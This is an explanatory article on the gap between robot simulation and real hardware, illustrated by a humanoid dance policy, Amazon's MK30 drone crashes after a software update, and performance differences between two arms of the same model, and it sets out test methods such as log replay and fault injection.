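# Physical hazards missing from simulation when a robot is upgraded

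## What robot simulation leaves out, and what an upgrade changes

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would behave, such as how far a joint turns under a given torque, where a foot meets the ground, or what a camera would record. Engineers train and check robots in simulators because runs on real machines are slow, need supervision and sometimes break the machine. Simulated runs cost little, thousands can go on at once, and the program gives exact positions and contacts that a real robot has to estimate. However, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that simulation cannot supply the physics it only approximates.

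The approximation matters when a working robot receives a capability upgrade, meaning a change of policy, software or settings that lets it do more, move faster or work in new places. (A policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns sensor readings into robot commands.) The new policy may have been trained almost entirely in simulation, but it will run on robots with worn gears, warm motors, delayed messages and sensor errors that nobody programmed into the simulator. These robots also differ slightly from one another, and people walk past them.

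### From the simulator to the robot

Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, taught a 43-second Japanese festival dance to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid that weighs about 35 kg. The training followed the usual route, reinforcement learning in simulation. The policy, a neural network, tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The training ran 2,048 simulated copies of the robot in parallel. The network took in 160 numbers and put out 29, one for each joint, 50 times a second. The score rose when the robot stayed close to the recorded dance and fell for abrupt commands, joints near their limits and unwanted contacts. Each practice run lasted at most ten simulated seconds.

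Shehata then replayed the finished policy in a second simulator, using the same runtime code as the robot, before testing it on hardware. The robot first tried each version while secured to a crane, and moved to the open floor only after a clean run.

One failure came from the file that carries a policy to the robot. The file also holds settings such as the stiffness and damping of each joint, and the training software sometimes wrote those settings wrongly. The network was correct and the file loaded without an error, but the robot trembled, veered and fell. Shehata traced the fault to random variation that was meant for the training runs but ended up in the exported file. A good result in simulation therefore applies to the policy, but not necessarily to the file that reaches the robot.

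### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two gaps that roboticists often treat as a single "sim-to-real gap." The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real robot and environment. The performance gap is the difference between how the same policy performs in simulation and in reality.

The reality gap has two main parts, one for physics and one for sensing:

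G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and a is the command. T is the rule that gives the next state, and O is the rule that gives the sensor readings. D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and E takes the average over situations that the real robot meets. The formula compares what happens next when the simulated and real robots start in the same state and receive the same command. Engineers can approximate this quite directly by replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware and comparing the responses, as the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) recommends in *Physical AI*.

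The performance gap is simpler:

G_perf = |J_sim − J_real|

J is the policy's expected return, which is the total score it collects in a run, averaged over many runs. Later points usually count slightly less than earlier ones. J_sim is this average in the simulator, and J_real is the average on the robot.

The gap can also be measured in speed or distance instead of a score. In *SHOES* (2026), a study of legged robots with footwear, a barefoot robot walked backward at about 0.15 m/s, half the commanded speed. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go2 hardly drifted in simulation but went well off course on the real, unmodified robot, especially when walking sideways in one direction.

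J is a weak measure of safety because it averages whatever the designer chose to reward. A fall in one run out of ten thousand barely changes J, and a blow to a bystander does not change it at all if the score has no term for bystanders. The gap between J in simulation and J in reality can also mislead, because a policy that falls over immediately in both has a gap of about zero.

A large reality gap does not always produce a large performance gap, either. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can transfer if it is robust to the differences. Shehata's robot is a small example. A walking robot estimates its own position, and the estimate drifts. One version of the dance policy had trained with position errors that averaged out to zero, and on hardware the robot kept correcting towards a false position. It finished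 the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. The next version trained with errors that persisted. Its simulated score was lower, at 35.4 compared with 40.3, but the robot danced unsupported on a hard floor for 22 seconds, so selecting by simulated score would have favoured the worse policy.

This is only one comparison, and Shehata did not keep the floor, operator and session the same across versions. The complete performances came later, after changes to the choreography, from versions trained with the drift model switched off. The result still shows that a version with a better simulated score can perform worse on the real robot.

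A more accurate simulator can also improve the real robot's performance. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a running policy for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They compared the robot's motion with the simulator's, adjusted the simulated joint friction and torque limits to bring the two closer, and trained again. The real robot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s.

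An upgrade is a choice between an old policy and a new one, so whether the simulator ranks the two correctly may matter more than the size of the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure of this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Engineers score several policies in simulation and on the robot, then correlate the results. A value near +1 means that improvement in simulation reliably predicts improvement on the robot, while a value near 0 means that it has little predictive value.

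### Five differences on the physical machine

Simulators usually model ideal joints, with motors that deliver torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command. Real actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints, lag, wear, and behave differently when hot. They also have friction and backlash (free play in the gears, which grows as the teeth wear). Simulators rarely model batteries either, though a drop in voltage lowers the available torque.

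Hardware variance is the difference between units of the same model in dimensions, friction, calibration or condition. It comes from manufacturing tolerances and from what happens to each unit after it is built. The simulator normally contains one nominal robot, taken from the design files. In one experiment, performance fell from 98% on one robot to 18% on another of the same model.

Communication inside a simulator is nearly perfect. A physical robot has latency, the time from a measurement to the action based on it, and jitter, the variation in that time from one message or control cycle to the next. It also loses some messages. Designers commonly make a robot slow to a safe stop when the communication link stays down too long, but simulators almost never include this behaviour, so the policy is first exposed to it after deployment.

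Many simulators model sensor errors as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, meaning random errors drawn from a bell curve whose spread never changes. Real errors depend on motion, temperature, light and the surface in view. They also persist, so a reading that is too high now will probably be too high a moment later. The Amazon MK30 drone crashes of December 2024 involved sensor errors of the kind these simulators leave out.

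Simulated people follow scripted motions, with a few basic reactions to the robot. Real people are less predictable. A policy can learn to exploit the script, for instance by never slowing down for a figure that always steps aside.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes sim-to-real transfer failures in legged robots mainly to actuators and communication delay. That ranking concerns whether the robot walks properly, so it is no reason to put people last when assessing the risk of injury.

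### Why "absent" is the wrong word

Most of these effects can be simulated. The toolkit mjlab has a setting for an actuator's minimum and maximum delay, and the simulator Gazebo accepts user-written noise functions. Often the effect is available but switched off. For example, in MuJoCo's *MjBaseSensor.cs*, a file from an older release of that simulator, sensor noise is a single number that defaults to zero. Descriptions of simulators often treat these effects as absent, which is reasonably accurate for what many people run. NVIDIA's teaching module *What Is Sim-to-Real?* lists friction, backlash and thermal effects among the things that motor models lack.

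Engineers usually don't know the true distribution of the values, how they occur together, or how they change over months. Miller and colleagues, for example, timed messages to Spot's motors and plotted the whole spread of delays, but their simulator used a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. They also estimated sensor noise from a cautious walking gait, although the policy was going to run. Neither shortcut did visible harm on the running track, where Spot reached its top speed. But a simulator with a fixed delay never trains the policy on unusually late messages.

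Simulating hazards independently can understate how often they occur together. If a hot motor, a low battery and a congested network each occur independently in one simulated run out of ten, all three occur together in one run out of a thousand. On a real robot, they might occur together every day at the end of a long shift.

Changes over time are even harder to simulate. *Physical AI* advises varying each simulated quantity on its true timescale. The mass of an object stays fixed within a run, sensor noise changes with every reading, and actuator response drifts slowly with temperature and wear. Few practice runs are long enough to include any of that drift, and Shehata's lasted ten seconds. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) notes that engineers have to repeat their measurements of a robot when they replace its actuators, when the actuators degrade,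 or when they move the policy to a different robot platform.

### Three ways to bring the differences into a test

Domain randomization means training or testing in many simulations whose physical parameters vary at random. For each run, Miller and colleagues drew the static friction between foot and ground from a range of 0.3 to 1.0 and added or removed up to 2.5 kg of body mass. They kept joint friction, damping and torque limits fixed. *Physical AI* warns that even a wide range helps little if almost no samples fall near the true value, and that too wide a range makes a policy overcautious. Randomization also does not help with a quantity that nobody varied. Shehata randomized the friction of the floor but not its softness, and foam flooring still reliably caused every version to fail.

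In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real controllers, motors or sensors run with a simulation of the rest of the system. Engineers might bolt one real knee motor to a bench, let the simulator calculate the load from the rest of the body, and apply that load with a second motor. The test then includes the knee motor's actual lag and heating. Shehata's replay in the second simulator did not go this far, because it used the robot's real code but no real motor.

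Fault injection means deliberately adding a fault, such as a delay, a weak joint or a false reading, to see how the system responds. A team could delay every fiftieth message by a tenth of a second and see whether the robot stumbles. Miller and colleagues did something similar with the floor when they spread soap and water on plexiglass plates and ran Spot across them. The robot slipped and recovered, once after a knee had hit the ground.

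### How an upgrade changes the risk

The old controller worked with the same worn gears and delayed messages, but an upgrade changes how much they matter. It can do this in three ways, and a single upgrade may do all three. This grouping is a working one for comparing cases, not an established classification.

An upgrade can let a robot move faster or apply more force or torque. Spot's standard controller has a top speed of 1.6 m/s, while a learned policy reached 5.2 m/s. At the higher speed, the same robot has more than ten times the kinetic energy and travels 52 cm in a tenth of a second instead of 16 cm. Harder motion also reaches limits that gentle motion does not. When Miller and colleagues commanded Spot to accelerate to 4 m/s, its legs swung forward more slowly than in simulation because the model left out limits on the power supply. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend low speeds and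 gentle manoeuvres to reduce the reality gap, so a robot running in a faster mode loses that protection.

An upgrade can also make the robot depend more on one signal or link. If the old controller barely used the position estimate and the new one steers by it, the same drift does more damage, even though no sensor has got worse. Shehata's final policies followed the estimated position. During a continuous 9.7-minute performance, the robot occasionally lost and regained its balance, slipping back a few centimetres each time. It ended about 1.5 m behind its starting point, which was only a nuisance on an empty stage.

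An upgrade can also raise exposure, through longer hours, more units or more people nearby, even if each robot moves much as before. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 operating hours will occur about every three and a half years in one robot working eight hours a day. In a fleet of a hundred robots working twenty hours a day, it will occur about every five days. If the upgrade has also moved the robots out from behind a fence, someone may be standing next to one when it fails.

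## Sensor noise and the Amazon MK30 drone crashes of December 2024

Amazon uses the MK30 drone to deliver parcels of up to about 5 pounds (2.3 kg). It takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like a small plane at about 67 mph, and flies and lands without a pilot at the controls. Amazon began delivering to customers with it in Arizona and Texas in November 2024. On 16 December the company was testing new software for the drone at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, when two MK30s shut off their propellers in mid-air.

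### Two crashes in four minutes

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the most detailed account. Shortly before 10 a.m. the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to an asphalt pad to land. It cut power to all six propellers while still 217 feet (66 m) up. Four minutes later a second drone did the same thing 183 feet (56 m) above the taxiway. Nobody was hurt, though one drone caught fire on the ground, according to an earlier Bloomberg story that GeekWire quotes.

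If we ignore air resistance, a drone that loses power at 66 m reaches the ground in 3.7 seconds at about 130 km/h. At its maximum weight of 82 pounds (37 kg), the MK30 would hit with about as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car moving at 20 km/h.

Stopping the propellers is normally the last step of a landing, and it is important on a drone with exposed blades. Here they stopped 66 m above the ground. In record WPR25LA063, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of engine power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a third-party copy of the record, reproduces that wording. The agency also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a touchdown, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed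 after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

Bloomberg reported that the faulty altitude reading started with the lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. But the NTSB's wording suggests that the update was responsible, and it mentions no broken part. If so, the same lidar might have caused no trouble in the same conditions before the update.

The second crash suggests that the two crashes had a shared cause. Each drone carried its own lidar, and two unrelated hardware faults would be very unlikely to occur within four minutes of each other, but both drones had the new software and flew in the same weather. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Here it brought down whole aircraft, so a spare drone would have been no protection.

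### Was it raining?

The sources disagree about what confused the lidar. Claims Journal reports that the NTSB found the update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain, and that both drones were flying through light rain. Bloomberg had reported in January 2025 that Amazon traced the crashes to a software issue related to light rain. However, FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

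The probable cause mentions neither rain nor lidar, so it doesn't settle this. RecallCheck's copy lists the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), a category that concerns visibility and distance from clouds and is compatible with light rain.

Both accounts could be true. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a different MK30 crash, at the same range in February 2025, uses a weather observation made 20 minutes after the crash at the airport station, one nautical mile from the accident site. If the December report used the same station, its weather entry could be dry despite a light shower at the range that morning. This is an unconfirmed guess about the source of that entry.

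Rain still seems the likelier trigger. Bloomberg's account of it came from both the company and the investigators, and a routine weather entry is weak evidence against a light shower a mile away. The MK30's altitude sensing also had a known weakness of this kind. Amazon wrote in a post about its drone testing that dust could sometimes interfere with one of the altitude sensors and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong reading of its position relative to the ground. But whether rain was the trigger remains unresolved, and the answer affects which tests would have caught the fault.

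### Why simulated noise rarely produces a false landing

A raindrop or dust grain close to a lidar can reflect a pulse before the pulse reaches the ground, and the early echo looks like a nearby surface. Wet asphalt can also weaken the true echo, because a film of water reflects much of the light away from the sensor. Amazon has not explained exactly how the MK30's software went wrong, but a simulator would need to include errors of this kind.

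Suppose a simulated lidar has the usual bell-curve noise, with a typical error of 10 cm. For a drone at 66 m to get a reading near zero, the error would have to be 660 times the typical size, which will not happen in any practical number of simulated flights. Raising the typical error to 1 m would make the simulated drone fly a little less smoothly, but its lidar would still never show it at ground level.

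The persistence of real errors also weakens the most common defence against noise, averaging. Let σ be the typical error of one reading (its standard deviation) and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two readings, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of the mean of n readings is then

σ_mean = σ √( [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n )

The formula comes from adding variances. Each of the n readings contributes a variance of σ². Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρσ², because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the mean, and the square root of that variance is the mean's typical error.

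Averaging 25 independent readings reduces the error to 0.20σ. If the readings' errors are correlated with ρ = 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.72σ, about the same as averaging two independent readings. More readings barely help, since the error never drops below 0.71σ however many the software averages. For a lidar with a 10 cm error, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to 2 cm if they are independent, but only to 7 cm if ρ = 0.5.

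The formula assumes that every pair of readings is equally correlated, but readings far apart in time are usually less correlated. It also leaves out constant bias. Early echoes from rain always make the measured distance too short, and averaging many such readings gives a precise but wrong answer.

Persistence matters even more when software acts only after several readings agree. Suppose that 1% of lidar readings falsely show the ground and that the software cuts the propellers after ten such readings in a row. (These numbers are invented, as the MK30's rule is not public.) If the false readings are independent, the chance that any given ten are all false is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If instead each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, because the drone is in a patch of drizzle, the chance rises to 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260, even though false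 readings still make up 1% of the total. Two simulators could therefore have the same lidar error rate, yet a drone that passes in the one with independent errors would crash within minutes in the one with persistent errors.

Policies that work from camera images have a related weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (October 2025), a robustness study of robot-arm policies that take in images and written instructions, altered a standard set of simulated tasks in seven ways, including changes to the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, sensor noise and the robot's starting pose. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with viewpoint and starting pose among the most damaging. A shifted camera causes a persistent error, because every frame is off in the same way and more frames don't correct it. The study ran in simulation, so it measures how sensitive the policies are but provides little evidence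 of how often cameras shift on working robots.

### The missing contact switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, detected the ground with a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs on its underside that pushed in when the drone touched down. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

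Three people familiar with the situation said that the lack of this backup might have mattered. If the two-of-three rule worked as described, a false lidar reading of "landed" at 66 m would not have stopped the propellers, because neither of the two switches would have been pressed.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the newer drone was safer and more reliable than its predecessors. Kudrna did not describe how the replacements work, so the claim is hard to assess. Amazon may also have removed the sensors because the MK30 has less need to detect touchdown on unfamiliar ground. It drops its parcels from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers'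 gardens.

Amazon is right that a backup switch is not automatically an improvement. Two switches of the same type can fail together, for instance if mud or ice holds both in, and under a two-of-three rule they would then override a working lidar. Still, the MK27's arrangement protected against the error that brought down the two MK30s, and the software then running on the MK30 evidently had no equivalent protection.

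The benefit of voting depends heavily on how independent the sensors are. Say that each of three sensors gives a false "landed" signal once in 1,000 flights, so p = 0.001. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same flight is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each sensor's false signals come from a cause that affects all three at once. That cause alone produces a false landing on 0.1 × 0.001 of flights, or 1 in 10,000. The independent failures add another 2 or 3 in a million, which hardly changes the total. Sharing one false signal in ten has made the system over thirty times worse.

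More sensors of the same kind would not fix this. With five sensors and a three-of-five vote, independent failures would cause about one false landing in 100 million flights, but the shared cause would still produce one in 10,000. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle is usually better. Drizzle that causes false lidar echoes does not press a switch or affect the satellite signals used for a second height estimate.

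Small differences in the rate of false landings matter at scale. FLYING reports that Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At 3 false landings per million flights, that would mean about 1,500 a year, compared with 50,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Both rates are invented for illustration.

Requiring all three sensors to agree on a landing has its own risk, because if one sensor misses a real touchdown, the propellers keep turning on the ground. In the February 2025 crash, an MK30 descended to avoid another drone, struck a cart that the testers had placed below it, and came to rest beside the cart. It then rose again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the failure to stay clear of the cart and did not explain the second ascent, so a missed touchdown may not have been the cause, but the crash shows the danger of a drone that still has power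 after reaching the ground.

Shared software can also make independent sensors fail together. If one program filters the readings from all three sensors before the vote, a mistake in that program can corrupt all three votes. FAA documents describe the MK30 as having a camera and avionics system with redundancy for critical systems, and Amazon describes removing weak points such as a single power source that supplies both a component and its backup. These precautions help when a part stops working, but they do much less if the altitude reading is wrong while every part works.

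Accidents within a drone fleet can also share a cause. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a US pilots' group, argued that the collisions pointed to a systemic problem. The NTSB was still reviewing them when FLYING reported on them.

### Tests that could have exposed the fault

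Log replay seems the most promising test for this case. Engineers save the raw sensor readings from ordinary flights, run them through both the old and the new software, and look for moments when the new version registers a landing while other records show the drone in the air. Because the readings come from real weather over real surfaces, their errors have the right size and persistence without anyone having to model them. The readings must be raw because altitudes the old software had already cleaned up would not show the errors that matter.

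Replay can't show where the new software would have taken the drone, because the recorded drone flew under the old software. That matters little here, since the engineers need only find the first false landing. Replay might also have caught the fault whether or not it rained on 16 December, provided the logs covered the conditions that triggered it.

Getting enough coverage is harder. By early 2025 Amazon had made 5,166 test flights with the MK30, totalling 1,300 hours. If 5% of those flights took place in rain, there would be 258 to replay. Replaying all 258 without a false landing would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 86 (by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of clean trials). That limit is far too loose for approving a delivery fleet, but the replay would probably have caught this fault if it was as common in rain as two crashes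 in four minutes suggest.

Tests in a spray or fog chamber can fill gaps in the logs. Engineers aim the lidar at a surface a known distance away, then vary the amount of water, the size of the drops, and the wetness and colour of the surface. They can test dust the same way. For a hardware-in-the-loop test, they would send the live readings to the drone's real flight computer. But a chamber is much shorter than 66 m, and a fixed lidar isn't exposed to the spray from a drone's own propellers. If FLYING's account of the weather is right, a rain chamber might not have revealed the fault.

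Engineers can use fault injection to test how the drone responds to false sensor readings without modelling the weather. While a simulated drone hovers at 66 m, they overwrite the lidar reading with "10 cm" for a tenth of a second, then half a second, then two seconds, and check whether the propellers stop. They repeat this at different heights and stages of the flight, and with two sensors wrong at once. Even a basic simulator can run the test, because it only has to supply the false number and apply the drone's real landing rule. A sensible rule would reject the reading, since a drone that was 66 m up a moment ago cannot already be on the ground.

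Amazon uses fault injection. In one test its engineers stop one of the six motors in flight, and in another they disable the main flight computer to check that a backup takes over. They repeat both tests at different points in a mission, including just after launch and at delivery. Both simulate the loss of a part, but when a sensor reports a false altitude, it is still running and the computer has no indication that the reading is wrong. A backup computer with the same software and the same lidar reading would presumably cut the propellers as well. Amazon's description mentions no test in which a sensor gives a plausible but wrong reading, although it is a short public account and the company may run such tests without publicizing them.

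The last safeguard is a restricted flight range, and at Pendleton it worked in that the drones fell where there were no customers. Amazon spokesperson Sam Stephenson told GeekWire that the site exists to push aircraft past their limits and that the company expects incidents like these. That is a fair defence of having a test range, but it fits these two flights less well, because Bloomberg reported that the first drone had just completed a routine practice delivery, and light rain is not an extreme condition for a delivery service.

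Testing at the range also seems to have exposed the fault before the new software reached customers. FLYING describes the flights as tests of a software upgrade, and Amazon says its customer deliveries continued safely until it paused them on 17 January 2025. This is likely but unconfirmed, because none of the accounts states which version the customers' drones were running at the time of the crashes. Amazon said the crashes were not the primary reason for the pause, which it attributed to the dust problem. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the company's changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

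Testing at a single range can miss hazards found in other climates. Amazon knew that Phoenix would be dustier than its other locations, but it learned how dust affected the altitude sensor only from flights in customer service. An upgrade that passes tests in Oregon may still need a staged rollout, starting with a few drones in each new climate. The response at the range was also too slow to save the second drone. Someone would have had to recognise the first crash as a possible software fault and stop every aircraft running that version within four minutes. They would also have needed a way to bring those aircraft down without relying on the faulty altitude readings.

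## Hardware variance between two robots of the same model

The two MK30s failed in the same way because they ran the same software, apparently under the same conditions. But the same software can behave very differently on two robots of the same model.

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, tested this on two Franka Research 3 arms, one from 2022 and the other from 2024. This seven-jointed model is common in research laboratories. Both arms ran the same controller, the low-level program that turns commands into motor torques. They also had the same settings for inertia and gravity compensation, so those settings could not explain a difference.

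### The replay and the box task

In the first test, which used no policy, Lee and colleagues recorded a movement of 180 time steps on Robot 1 and sent the same commands to Robot 2 fifty times, always from the same starting pose. Robot 2's hand was off the recorded path by 32.6 mm on average. When Robot 1 repeated its own commands, the error was 6.3 mm.

In the second test, the robot had to lift a box from the floor onto a desk. Lee and colleagues used 50 demonstrations recorded on Robot 1 to fine-tune π0.5, a large pre-trained policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction. The fine-tuned policy reproduced the recorded commands, and it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts (98%) on Robot 1 but only 9 of 50 (18%) on Robot 2.

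Another version of the policy predicted how far the hand should move instead of which command to send. A small program, the Action Adapter, then worked out the command that would produce that movement on the arm in use. This version succeeded in 96% of attempts on Robot 1 and 84% on Robot 2.

Chance can't explain the drop to 18%, because nine successes in 50 attempts imply a true rate on Robot 2 between about 10% and 31%. A different camera view is also unlikely to be the main cause, since the version that scored 84% relied on cameras too.

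Lee and colleagues suspect wear, manufacturing variation and small differences in set-up, such as cable tension, but they did not separate the effects of these factors. The two-year age difference makes wear plausible, but Franka may also have changed parts or assembly between 2022 and 2024. The experiment shows that such a drop can happen, but it compared only one pair of arms, so it provides very little evidence about how often.

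### A command is not a motion

An arm's controller acts a bit like a spring, pulling the hand towards a target with a force that weakens as the hand gets close. Friction and gravity can stop the hand before it arrives, so the arm usually moves less than commanded. The shortfall depends on the friction in that arm's joints and on the controller's gains, which set the spring's stiffness.

Let g be the fraction of a commanded step that an arm actually makes. To move the hand by a distance d on arm A, the person giving the demonstration has to command d/g_A. The policy copies that command, and on arm B it produces

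actual movement = (g_B / g_A) · d

Suppose that arm A moves 80% of each commanded distance and arm B moves 70% (these numbers are invented). A policy that has learned to compensate for arm A's error commands 12.5 mm to move the hand 10 mm, but the same command moves arm B's hand only 8.75 mm. Over a 300 mm lift, arm B's hand ends up 37.5 mm short unless something corrects it.

The policy may be able to detect the shortfall from camera images. However, if it was trained to imitate 50 demonstrations, they probably included few examples of a hand that stopped short, so the policy may fail to recover.

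Lee and colleagues also changed the controller gains on the box task, with 20 attempts at each setting. With gains 1.5 times as high as in training, the command-copying policy reached too far and never grasped the box. With gains half as high as in training, it succeeded in 25% of attempts and got stuck on the edge of the desk in the rest. When they added metal pieces to the box, raising its weight from 90 g to 530 g, every attempt failed because the arm could no longer lift it. These tests confirm that this kind of policy is very sensitive to how the arm moves in response to a command, but they don't show why Robot 2 differed from Robot 1.

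Calibration errors work differently. If a joint's zero position is off by a small angle θ, the error at a hand a distance L away is roughly

error ≈ L · θ (with θ in radians)

An offset of 0.5 degrees is 0.0087 radians, so at 0.8 m the hand is off by about 7 mm. Keeping the error below 1 mm would require an offset under 0.07 degrees. A constant offset matters most when the policy commands absolute positions, because most of it cancels out when the policy commands small relative steps.

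The policy in the box task learned entirely from a real arm. A policy trained on a simulator's nominal robot has the same limitation as one trained on Robot 1, because it also learns commands that suit one set of gains and friction values.

### How far units differ

The best published measurements of a fleet's dimensions come from *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson and colleagues, 2024), which reports three distances for the positions of the robot bases in each of 12 ALOHA 2 workcells, low-cost stations with two arms each. The first distance ranged from 731.5 to 736 mm, excluding one entry of "7331", which is presumably a misprint for about 733. The other two ranged from 268 to 278.5 mm and from 268.5 to 279.5 mm.

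Most of the cells had similar measurements. For the second distance, eight of the twelve were within 1.5 mm of the average, but one was 6.5 mm below it. A random pair of cells would leave that one out five times out of six. The measurements cover only the positions of the bases. Zhao and colleagues took them several months after their experiments, though they report that similar discrepancies existed during the experiments.

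A policy can still work when robots differ in their dimensions. The ALOHA 2 fleet was uncalibrated, yet its policies could insert plastic gears with millimetre precision, and the shirt-hanging policy had some successes in another building on a robot it wasn't trained on. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the policies track the gripper visually and steer it relative to the object, which would make a misplaced base matter less.

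Daniele (2023), in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, compared variation within one robot with variation between robots. The robots were small, cheap cars that follow lanes in a model town. Nine runs of the same software on one car gave a standard deviation of 1.3 cm in its position across the lane. Three runs on each of three cars gave 3.4 cm. If run-to-run and car-to-car differences are independent, their variances add:

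σ²_total = σ²_run + σ²_unit

This gives σ_unit = √(3.4² − 1.3²) ≈ 3.1 cm, so differences between the cars account for about 85% of the variance. Three cars are too few for a precise estimate, but repeating the test on one car would have missed most of the variation.

Newer benchmarks often do not establish whether results hold across robots of the same model. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which compares policies on a set of low-cost robot arms, ran each task on only one robot cell and lists reproducibility across cells as unanswered. The set-up also varied within a single cell, where the front camera was misaligned for every policy but one.

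### What this does to an upgrade

Testing an upgrade on the laboratory's robot covers only one unit. That unit often also supplied the training data, so the test won't reveal problems caused by the policy adapting to that robot's particular errors. The unit may also be better maintained than the robots in the field.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) avoids this problem by testing on robots that supplied no training data. The researchers trained policies on up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots and tested every policy 60 times on each of two other G2s. They mostly discuss the combined results, but the separate results for each robot are more useful for judging an upgrade. The table gives each robot's successes out of 60 before and after a change of policy.

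| Task and new policy | Test robot 1 | Test robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone charging, policy retrained offline on fleet data | 41 → 45 | 31 → 54 |
| Stool assembly, policy trained on the experience of 8 robots | 50 → 41 | 48 → 49 |
| Phone packaging, policy trained on the experience of 96 robots | 47 → 59 | 48 → 59 |

A team that tests on only one robot can't find out whether another of the same model would give different results. The phone-charging upgrade showed almost no benefit on test robot 1 but a very large one on test robot 2. For stool assembly, testing only on robot 2 would have missed a decline on robot 1. The first two rows are among the most uneven in the study, and with 60 attempts per robot, the stool result could easily be chance.

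A high score on two test robots doesn't guarantee the same result across a fleet. During the 96-robot training run, Robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while Robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Hardware may not be the cause, because the policy was still changing and the robots' stations and operators may also have differed. Still, a fleet's average success rate can look good even when a few units fail most of the time.

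More precise skills are harder to transfer because they tolerate smaller differences between units. The second ALOHA 2 distance had a standard deviation of 2.7 mm. Suppose hand position varied between units by the same amount, followed a bell curve, and was not corrected by a camera. A skill that tolerates an error of 10 mm would then work on practically every unit. One that tolerates 3 mm would work on about 73%, and one that tolerates 1 mm on only 29%. An upgrade from placing cups to inserting plugs could therefore fail on most of a fleet even if the robots' hardware stayed the same.

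Faster operation can also change how the arm moves in response to a command. Lee and colleagues doubled the command rate from 15 to 30 a second, which should make the arm work faster. The success rate of the command-copying policy fell by 48%, because each command had less time to take effect and the arm didn't move far enough. The version with the Action Adapter kept its success rate and cut the time to complete the task from 12.4 to 8.1 seconds.

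### Remedies and their limits

**Calibrating each unit.** The Action Adapter starts with a calibration that takes about a minute. The arm makes 500 small random movements, and the program fits a linear rule to them:

u = W · Δp + b

Here Δp is the desired movement, u is the command that should produce it, and W and b are fitted to that arm. During the task, the program adjusts W and b after every step by comparing the predicted movement with the actual one.

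The initial calibration alone gave a success rate of 15% on the box task, compared with 96% when the adjustments continued during the task. The relation between command and motion changes with the arm's posture and load, so a single fit soon becomes inaccurate. Replay error also depended heavily on the calibration movements. It was 6.4 mm with random movements, 67 mm with circles and 144 mm with squares. A neat, repetitive calibration routine could leave the arm less accurate than no calibration at all.

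Calibration of this kind also depends on the arm's own readings, because an arm normally calculates its hand position from its joint angles. If a joint's zero position is wrong by half a degree, the calculated hand position is wrong too, and the Action Adapter cannot detect the error. Finding it requires an outside reference, such as a fixed point for the hand to touch or a camera that tracks the hand.

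Defining actions as positions made the policy in the box task portable, but a position doesn't specify force. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same movement can involve very different forces on an object. That could matter for safety, because the Action Adapter increases the command when a hand moves too little. This was useful with the heavier box because it let the arm lift the extra weight.

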